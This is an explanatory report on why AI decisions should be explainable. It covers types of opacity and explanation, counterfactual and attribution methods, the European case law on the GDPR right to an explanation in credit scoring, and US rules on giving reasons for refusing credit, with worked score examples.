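# Why AI decisions should be explainable: the reasons given in ethics and law

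## What people ask for when they ask for explainable AI

Explainable AI, often shortened to XAI, is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with their results. The phrase also refers to a demand people tend to make after software has helped to decide something about them. In 2009, Washington, D.C. tried to improve its schools by introducing IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and was used in deciding whom to dismiss. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could "justify evaluating people by a measure" that they could not explain. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have such a right, and her introduction recounts the episode as a real-life parallel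 to Kafka's *The Trial*.

Bax wanted a justification, and she thought she needed an explanation to get one. In principle, a school district could publish the model's arithmetic without defending it, or defend the policy of rating teachers without explaining any individual score. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, attributes much of the confusion in the field to this sort of ambiguity, in which people use one word for several requests and an answer that satisfies one may be useless for another.

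### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot explain its outputs. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so a model can be opaque to a teacher but not to the company that wrote it. The paper reserves the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which only the users cannot explain the outputs.

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people may not understand how an AI system works. Her division is the best known, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates it. The reasons are secrecy, when somebody conceals how the system works; lack of training, when the person doesn't have the technical training to follow it; and complexity, when the system works in a way that no human could follow in human terms.

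When a system is opaque because its operators keep it secret, disclosure solves the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Frank Pasquale's work on financial and search algorithms, whose operators hid systems that outsiders could have understood. Sometimes a short description of the method is enough. To detect overpaid benefits, the Australian government used an algorithm that calculated each claimant's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Vredenburgh's account suggests that anyone with seasonal work can see what is wrong with this method as soon as they hear it, without training in statistics.

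Disclosure helps much less when a system is opaque because it is complex. If a company published the millions of numerical weights inside a large neural network, hardly anyone would understand the system better. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats this kind of opacity as intrinsic to large deep-learning systems. The remedies are then a simpler model, a method that approximates the complex one, or some substitute for explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes substitutes for cases where nobody can explain individual decisions: stable published principles about what the model is meant to do and not do, short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. It is not obvious where the reasons in such a letter would come from if nobody can explain the decision, though presumably they would come from the rule that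 the organisation is prepared to defend. A new reviewer, however, can correct a wrong decision without finding out why the model went wrong.

People who lack the training to understand the documents need plain language, or someone who can read the documents for them. Giving them more documents will not help. Vredenburgh suggests free access to experts.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, conclude that the best way to make a system transparent depends on what made it opaque. Real systems are often opaque for more than one reason. IMPACT was both proprietary and complex, so a court order to publish it would have ended the secrecy but left the teachers facing the complexity.

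### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a driver renews her car insurance and the price has risen from £520 to £680. The insurer states on its website that software sets its prices, lists the data the software uses and reports how well it predicts claims. Disclosing facts about a system in this way is called transparency. It might help a regulator, but it does not tell the driver why she is paying £160 more. The decision, or the system that made it, is explainable if someone can tell her why in terms she can use. Some writers use "transparency" more broadly. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson et al., 2022), for example, counts explanation as one facet of transparency.

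The driver telephones her insurer and learns that she has moved to a postcode where car theft is more common. This is a case-level explanation, which accounts for one decision. A system-level explanation would tell her how postcode, mileage and past claims affect prices for all the insurer's customers. She needs the case-level explanation to check that the insurer has her address right. A campaigner who suspects that insurers overcharge certain neighbourhoods needs the system-level explanation, which a single customer's letter will not provide. Yao makes the same point about models in general, arguing that a detailed account of one output can't replace knowledge of the rules a model follows across many outputs.

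So far the driver has heard only causal explanations, which describe what brought the price about. She may believe all of them and still want to know why a careful driver should pay more because there are thieves in her street. The insurer might reply that it pays out more there, and that customers elsewhere would otherwise have to cover the cost. This is a normative explanation, which gives the reasons that are supposed to justify a decision or the rule behind it. The driver can dispute those reasons without knowing anything about how the software calculates. Bax's question called for a normative explanation. Vredenburgh also lists intentional explanation, which gives a person's motives for acting. It fits the manager who chose the pricing policy better than it fits the software.

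### What the technical methods produce

Computer scientists have mostly worked on causal explanation, and two of their methods are especially common. Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to an output, relative to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is the insurer's average customer, who pays £500, the driver's £680 might break down into £140 more for her postcode, £60 more for her high mileage and £20 less for her years without a claim. If the baseline is the same driver a year earlier, when she paid £520, the postcode accounts for the whole £160 increase and the mileage for none of it, because she drives as much as she did before. Both breakdowns are correct, but a driver who doesn't know the baseline could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either.

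Such breakdowns may also mean little to people. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box*, the influential features rarely match the categories in which people perceive and reason. That seems right for an X-ray, where the inputs are pixels, but too strong for an insurer's spreadsheet, where the columns have names like "postcode".

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in the input for the decision to change. If the driver had hoped to pay less than £650, at least two such statements are true: average mileage would have reduced the price to £620, and her old address would have kept it at £520. She can drive less, but she is unlikely to move house for a lower price. A counterfactual can therefore give a person something to act on without revealing the model, which is part of its appeal to companies that want to keep it secret. However, the insurer can choose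 which of the true statements to send her, and none of them shows whether mileage should affect the price.

Some models need no such method because they serve as their own explanation. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of questions with an answer at the end of each branch, so a reader can trace how it decided a case. Nobody can read a large neural network like that, so engineers add an explanation afterwards. In one technique that Vredenburgh describes, they build a simpler stand-in with explicit rules and test whether its outputs match those of the original on new cases. A good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stand-in may reach the same prices in a different way and then differ from the original on an unusual driver whom the test did not include. The concern is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

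A simplified explanation can still be good. Yao distinguishes between whether an explanation is accurate and whether it helps anyone understand, and gives the example of physics teachers, who start with Newtonian mechanics although relativity and quantum mechanics are closer to the truth. How much simplification is acceptable depends on how the person intends to use the explanation.

### Five questions to ask of any demand

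According to Yao, anyone who requests an explanation should say why they want an explanation rather than something else, what it should achieve, and how to judge whether it has succeeded. To pin down the request, it also helps to know who is asking, whom they are asking, and what they want explained.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, describe a case in which people need to understand different things about the same system. An AI system ranks job applicants using their CVs and test results, and a hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. A rejected applicant wants to understand one output. To answer for her choices, the manager may need to understand how the system uses information about applicants in general. A developer who wants to improve the system has to know how the code does this.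 A document written for the developer would be of little use to the applicant. The applicant also has to ask the employer, who may have bought the system and know little more about it than she does.

People most often skip the question of how to tell whether an explanation has succeeded. The recipient's satisfaction is an obvious but imperfect measure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites Tom Tyler's research, in which people accepted decisions more readily, even unfavourable ones, when the authorities gave explanations they could follow. But a soothing letter could presumably win acceptance for a wrong decision too. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Speith and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to explain everyday objects and found that they systematically overrated their understanding.

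Speith and colleagues would instead test what a person can do after receiving the explanation, such as predict what the system will do with a similar case, assess whether an output is sound, or intervene to change it. For a rejected applicant who wants to challenge the decision, a reasonable test is whether she can spot a mistake in it. Even then, the explanation may not be enough. Speith and colleagues distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and the system being fair. Understanding mainly provides that knowledge, and someone still has to correct any unfairness.

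People have asked for explanations of AI decisions in order to:

- contest a decision and have it corrected if it is wrong (contestability)
- find out what to change so as to get a better decision next time (recourse)
- expose discrimination
- make an identifiable person or body answer for a decision and face the consequences (accountability)
- see whether those who hold public power over them are using it with justification
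- know when to rely on a system and when to distrust it.

### Where the demand came from

Some of these purposes were already present in French law in the 1970s. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces today's European rules back to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their judgment. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them.

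Few other countries adopted similar provisions before the European Union's 1995 data protection directive. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave counted less than a handful in *Minding the machine* (2000). Article 15 of the directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 12 added a right to know "the logic involved", at least for decisions of that type. Companies could invoke trade secrets to limit what they disclosed, but not to refuse all information.

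Bygrave quotes two reasons the European Commission gave for the rule on automated decisions before the directive became law. The Commission wanted people to keep some influence over decisions about them, which they would lose if institutions judged them only by their "data shadow". It also feared that officials would defer to a computer's seemingly objective result and abdicate their own responsibility. Bygrave also inferred from article 12 that if people have a right to know the logic of a decision, the decision-makers must be able to understand that logic themselves and keep it documented. A firm that relied on a large neural network would find this hard.

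At the time, Bygrave thought such fully automated decisions were still far from widespread. Interest surged after 2016, when the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the directive's successor. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, set up a programme on explainable AI, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it alongside AI4EU, a European project on "human-centred AI". Some scholars read the GDPR as granting a legal right to an explanation, but others soon disputed this reading.

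## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

The case that largely settled the dispute over the GDPR began with a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The operator had bought the assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments, and CK wanted to know how the company had reached this result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, recounts her attempts to find out.

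She first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand where the score came from. The ruling became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused in January 2020 on the grounds that the company had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

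CK challenged the refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which now had to work out what exactly an order to explain obliges a company to hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
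- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (an age band, for example).

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation she received. The Vienna court saw a reason for such a check, because the score that the company disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, whereas the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right to information would be useless if companies could send people incorrect information. It referred its questions to the CJEU in February 2022 (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022, in German).

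CK was asking for a causal explanation of her own case. She needed to know what had produced the unfavourable score, and neither a general description of credit scoring nor an accurate account of the favourable score would have told her that.

### What the GDPR provides

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that processes personal data (the "controller") to inform people without waiting for them to ask. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, which is what a credit agency usually holds. The controller must disclose whether it makes automated decisions and, at least for the significant ones, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can request the same information, and CK relied on this right.

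Article 22 determines which decisions are covered. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The second paragraph allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the third paragraph entitles the person at least to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

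None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. The phrase appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which states that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman read the new regulation as creating a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises their argument in three steps: Articles 13 and 14 concern the general logic of a system, Article 22 gives a right not to be subject to certain decisions, and recitals are not legally binding. The first step is plausible because a company sends a notice when it collects someone's data, before any decision about them, so the notice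 can only describe the system. Article 15 is harder to fit into this argument because a person can make a request under it after a decision, although its wording is the same as in Articles 13 and 14.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought it mattered little whether the regulation contained a separate "right to explanation", because the rights it did contain together required explanation in practice. Someone with a right to contest a decision can hardly use it without knowing the grounds for the decision.

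The two sides disagreed about what makes information "meaningful". If it only has to describe the system correctly, a company can write one text for all its customers, but if it has to help a particular person use her rights, the company may have to tell her what counted in her case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubted a right to an explanation would achieve much in practice, partly because the GDPR's rules leave out many types of automated decisions.

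### When a score is a decision

CK's case raised a problem that the scholars' dispute did not settle. The operator had refused her, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score. A company in Dun & Bradstreet's position could say that it only supplies a score and decides nothing, while the operator could say that it doesn't know how the score was calculated.

Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a bank customer who was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. He asked SCHUFA to explain the logic of its procedure and to erase data about him. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender or another third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The duty to explain therefore falls on the agency,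 which knows how the score works.

The CJEU had suspended CK's case until it decided the SCHUFA case, and then asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer. The Vienna court said it did, because the SCHUFA judgment left open what the agency has to tell people.

### What the court decided for CK

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the court found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. It relied largely on the provision's purpose. It held that people are given this information mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3), and that they can't properly state their view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It cited Recital 71 in support. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument, although the court attached the right to a specific article.

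A company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data to obtain the result. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used them. The company must explain this even if its system is complex.

Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step in detail satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court objected to the "mere communication" of a formula, though it did not forbid companies to disclose one. As an example of what might suffice, it mentioned telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*,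 a Swiss legal commentary, describes as a good method. Such an explanation would have been more useful to CK if it had revealed, say, that the company had her address wrong than if it had revealed only that she would have passed at a different age.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify what the company told her. The CJEU gave her less than the expert had recommended, as it did not require the company to give her the formula or the comparison list. It pointed instead to other parts of the access right, which let her see the data about her to check that they are correct, and obtain the credit profile that the operator actually received. If that profile differs from the one the company showed her, the company has to explain the difference. These rights address the contradiction in her case quite directly, but they do not let her recalculate the score, so she still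 has to trust the company to some extent.

The CJEU also held that a company that considers part of the information a trade secret must submit that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state cannot fix the outcome of this weighing in advance. The procedure may also be the best opportunity to verify an explanation, since a judge or regulator, with an expert's help, can compare the formula with the explanation the person received.

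The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since an Austrian court first found that the company owed her an explanation.

### How national courts have applied the judgment

Another Austrian complainant had been waiting for the judgment. He had complained about a credit agency in December 2018, and the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) had suspended his case in *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024). According to that order, the agency had said that income, payment behaviour and line of business mattered most to its scores. A clean payment record gave a person a score between 1 and 3, and socio-demographic data determined the exact score. Younger people, for example, scored worse because the agency assumed they were more likely to default. The agency argued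 that further details of the calculation were a trade secret, and that in any case it had made no automated decision about the complainant.

The court ruled on 28 May 2025, as PPC Land reports in *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. It found that the agency's calculation counted as automated decision-making if other companies relied substantially on the scores. It rejected the agency's claim of secrecy because the agency had neither specified which information was secret nor submitted it for review, despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to describe how it had actually used the man's data. In its defence, the agency had given a reasonable system-level explanation, which might have helped a campaigner who objected to the treatment of young people but did not tell the man how his own data had produced his score.

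On 29 April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, required a credit agency to explain which data had affected a score, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth 2025). It held that general information about the basis of the calculation was not enough. This goes further than earlier rulings in the Netherlands and Austria, where courts had required only the weights that apply across all cases, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski 2026).

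Austria's highest administrative court has since narrowed the right. On 11 June, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A poor score could have led the company to refuse him payment by invoice or in instalments, without any human involvement. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the agency's appeal because it thought the possibility of such a refusal was enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment because the lower court had not established that a specific decision about the man had depended on the score and significantly affected him.

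The ruling fits the purpose the CJEU gave the right, since a person can't contest a decision that nobody made. However, someone who only suspects that a score has harmed him has to show that there was a decision before he learns anything about the logic, and the shop and the agency hold most of the evidence. The complainant in the May 2025 case might also have struggled under this rule, because the agency had rated his creditworthiness as very good.

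Sometimes a ban may serve a person better than an explanation. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited KSV1870, another credit agency, from using a complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without their consent. The ban protects the complainant from further automated scoring, but they don't learn from it what went wrong the first time.

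### Three European provisions compared

Two newer provisions of EU law give people a right to an explanation, as the GDPR does. They use similar language but apply in different situations.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
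| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system |
| Content | The logic involved, its significance and the expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The directive dates from 2023, and its provisions apply from 20 November 2026. Its duty to explain is much easier to trigger than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be involved. A bank therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal. Consumers can also act on the explanation, since the directive lets them ask for human intervention, express a view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because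 an ordinary phone contract with monthly payments is not a credit agreement.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers the widest range of subjects. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance among the uses covered. Article 86 also doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The person learns what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, which might include the considerations of the human who took it. But the article seems to be written for cases where one organisation both uses the system and takes the decision. In CK's case the operator decided, while Dun & Bradstreet ran the assessment, and it is not obvious which would have been the deployer who owes the explanation. The SCHUFA judgment closed a similar gap in the GDPR.

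Article 86 also applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it is irrelevant to consumer credit, where the directive takes precedence. Under that wording, Article 86 might still apply in a limited way if a lender explained the assessment but not how the system fitted into the rest of the procedure.

The date when people can start relying on Article 86 is uncertain. The AI Act originally set it as 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it kept its original date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet.

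The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which is still a proposal, would also change Article 22 of the GDPR. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. More companies could then automate decisions like the one in CK's case, which would make the explanation and the right to contest more important as safeguards.

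The United Kingdom has already moved in this direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally permit significant automated decisions but keep stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Australia has chosen a more modest duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations under its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use and what kinds of significant decisions the programs make or substantially support. An Australian in CK's position could learn that her phone company uses automated credit assessments, but this duty would not entitle her to learn why hers was negative.

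### Whether technical explanations meet the standard

Several researchers doubt that the methods companies use to explain their models can satisfy these laws. Górski argues that consumers receive either too little information, such as a notice that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no explanation of how they relate to the consumer's situation. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the consumer gains nothing.

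Górski bases his alternative on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and the steps of an argument that others can examine, but nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain as she decided the case. If she relied on an expert, she can't just report that the expert had decided. He thinks a bank should treat a credit score the same way, by giving the customer an argument based on the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules. In the terms of this report, he wants companies to add a normative explanation to the causal one.

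A justification could have helped CK. If the operator had written that it refuses customers above a certain risk of default, and that she was above it because of two unpaid bills, she could have disputed the bills or the threshold. But a company can write a persuasive justification for a decision that its system made on other grounds. CK had already received an account that did not match the assessment behind the refusal, and better arguments would not have corrected the mismatch. The CJEU protects people against this by requiring a company to explain the principles it "actually applied", so a justification can't replace the causal explanation. Górski concludes that the right to an explanation covers both, although his title suggests that a justification could replace the causal explanation.

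His evidence that people can't use technical explanations is also somewhat indirect. In the studies he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of common explanation methods, including passages that the software had marked as most relevant to its classification. A rejected borrower has an easier task when told that €200 more income a month would have changed the result.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) goes further, concluding that technical explanations alone do not meet the GDPR's right to contest a decision, and that companies should not be able to count them as an adequate effort to comply. It also questions whether a company should automate a decision at all if it can't give people enough support to contest it. This argument follows fairly naturally from the CJEU's reasoning, since the court treated the explanation as a means of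 challenging the decision.

Another criticism is that the explanations may be inaccurate. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanations from several fields of law, including data protection and product liability. It finds that each field needs explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements of any field. The methods' main weaknesses were in correctness, roughly what this report calls faithfulness, and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber have since reviewed the research that tries to connect law and explainable AI and, according to SmarterArticles, found that most of it fails to do so.

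*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to connect the act's requirements to explanation methods. A legal expert on the team grouped the requirements by criteria including whom an explanation addresses and what it explains. The team then translated them into technical properties such as faithfulness and robustness, noted whether each was mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranked explanation methods accordingly. The ranking could help a company choose a method, but it doesn't cover how the company words and delivers the explanation, which mattered a good deal to the CJEU.

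The problem of faithfulness is probably less serious in consumer credit than in other fields. Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, and that their experts can interpret these models directly. The banks use these interpretations mainly to improve the models, not to inform customers. Such a bank can find out why its model refused someone, but it still has to explain the reason to the customer in words she can use.

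## Reasons for refusing a loan: knowing what to change and spotting discrimination

A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and the amendment extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other characteristics.

The Senate committee responsible for the 1976 amendments expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves. This deterrent can work even if no applicant ever recognises discrimination from a letter. The committee wanted rejected applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example that they had changed jobs too recently. It also thought people could then correct mistakes in their records.

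### What the lender must write

Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give specific reasons. A lender may not merely cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low, according to a passage of the regulation quoted by BankersOnline, a website for bank staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary also requires the reasons to come from the scoring system if that system rejects an application before an employee looks at it.

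However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. An American refusal letter is therefore a short causal explanation of one case, without a justification, and the applicant may not learn how far she fell short.

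### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

A lender can only meet this duty if it can find out why its model refused someone. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to comply even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. A footnote added that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, so lenders had to be able to check the accuracy of these explanations, which might be impossible with some models. In effect, the bureau told lenders not to refuse people credit using a model they couldn't explain.

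The following year, the bureau addressed lenders who explained their refusals badly. According to JD Supra, Regulation B's sample form lists 23 reasons and leaves space for another. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders not to rely on this checklist if it did not contain their real reasons. For example, if a lender used an algorithm that refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. "Purchasing history" would probably not be adequate either if a lender had reduced a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases.

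The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the act and the regulation. The circulars only advised enforcement agencies on how to apply them. The official commentary also makes no exception for complex models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A lender that can't explain its model still risks losing a lawsuit, though it probably faces less risk of enforcement by the bureau than it did in 2023.

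### One refusal and two accurate lists of reasons

Even a lender that understands its model perfectly has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. Imagine a lender that calculates a score from three facts and approves anyone who reaches 20:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of dollars − 2 × missed payments + years in current job

An applicant earns $30,000, has missed two payments and has been in her job for four years. Her score is 15 − 4 + 4 = 15, so the lender refuses her.

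The official commentary accepts two ways of selecting the reasons. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose that all applicants earn $40,000 on average and have been in the same job for five years, while those who only just passed earn $32,000 and have been in the job for four years. The average number of missed payments is zero in both groups. With either group's averages as the baseline, a factor's share of the shortfall is its weight multiplied by the difference between her figure and the baseline.

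| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 25 | −5 | −4 | −1 | −10 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 20 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −5 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost most of her points because of her income. Compared with those who only just passed, she lost most of them because of her missed payments, and her years in the job made no difference. Both lists are accurate, as were the two breakdowns of the driver's insurance price, but an applicant who receives only one cannot know that the other exists.

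Neither list shows whether the weights are justified. In the formula, one missed payment lowers the score as much as $4,000 less income or two fewer years in a job. If the lender's records showed that people who had missed two payments repaid their loans as reliably as everyone else, the penalty would be hard to defend, but both lists would still correctly describe how the lender calculated her score. To challenge the penalty, she would need those records or a normative explanation of the rule.

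### What the applicant could change

The applicant may care more about how to get the loan than about how the lender ranks its reasons. Either an income of $40,000 or nine years in her job would bring her score to 20. Without the two missed payments, she would score 19, and the lender would still refuse her.

This fits badly with the list based on applicants who only just passed. Missed payments top that list, but removing them would not be enough to get her the loan, whereas five more years in her job would be, even though her time in the job contributed nothing to the shortfall. If she took the main reason as advice, she might spend years repairing her payment record and still be refused.

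Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a more direct answer in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They recommended an explanation that companies could give whether or not the law required it, which was already disputed in the case of the GDPR. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different one.

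Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the result she wants. If *x* is her actual data, *x′* the altered data, *f* the model and *y′* the desired result, the computer searches for the *x′* that minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is large when the model's output for the altered data is far from the desired result, *y′*. The second term measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ is the weight on the first term, and the computer increases it until the output is close enough to *y′*.

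Dollars and years have no common unit, so the authors suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies among people. If incomes typically vary by $10,000 and time in a job by two years, the applicant's extra $10,000 counts as a distance of 1 and her five extra years as 2.5, so she would be told to earn more. Among people whose time in a job typically varies by ten years, the five years count as only 0.5, and she would be told to stay in her job longer, even though her own circumstances are the same. The authors recommend giving people more than one counterfactual.

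Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined this proposal together with American refusal letters in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They object that a change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do. Nobody can just decide to earn a third more. The spread of incomes in a population shows how common such a difference is, but not how hard it would be for this applicant to raise her income by that much. A lender that knew more about her life could give more realistic advice, but it would have to ask intrusive questions.

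They also point out that a lender may choose among the possible explanations to suit its own interests. The applicant in the example has a third way to get approved, but it combines two changes, so a list of single changes would leave it out. Once the two missed payments are old enough to drop off her record, one more year in her job would bring her to 20. That may be much easier for her than getting a large pay rise, but she will hear of it only if the lender looks for combinations and decides to mention this one.

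Another objection is that changing one thing often changes others. The obvious way to earn $40,000 is to find a better-paid job, but then her years in the current job fall to zero and her score is only 16, so she would need $48,000 to pass. The new job may also affect her outside the loan application, for instance by coming with worse health insurance. Finally, the lender may revise its formula before she reaches the target, which is quite likely if she was advised to wait five years.

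These objections are strongest against a letter with a single counterfactual. A calculator on the lender's website would answer several of them, because the applicant could enter the salary of a job she was considering, set her years in the job to zero and see the result. She would not have to tell the lender about her plans. But the lender could not keep a formula this simple secret, because anybody who could see the scores for four well-chosen applicants could work out all the weights. The lender could still change the formula, unless it promised to honour the result for a certain period.

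### Whether a refusal letter can reveal discrimination

A refusal letter alone can sometimes expose discrimination. The lender might give a reason that the law prohibits, such as income from public assistance, or one that the applicant knows is false. But a lender that uses a formula can nearly always give a true reason that looks neutral.

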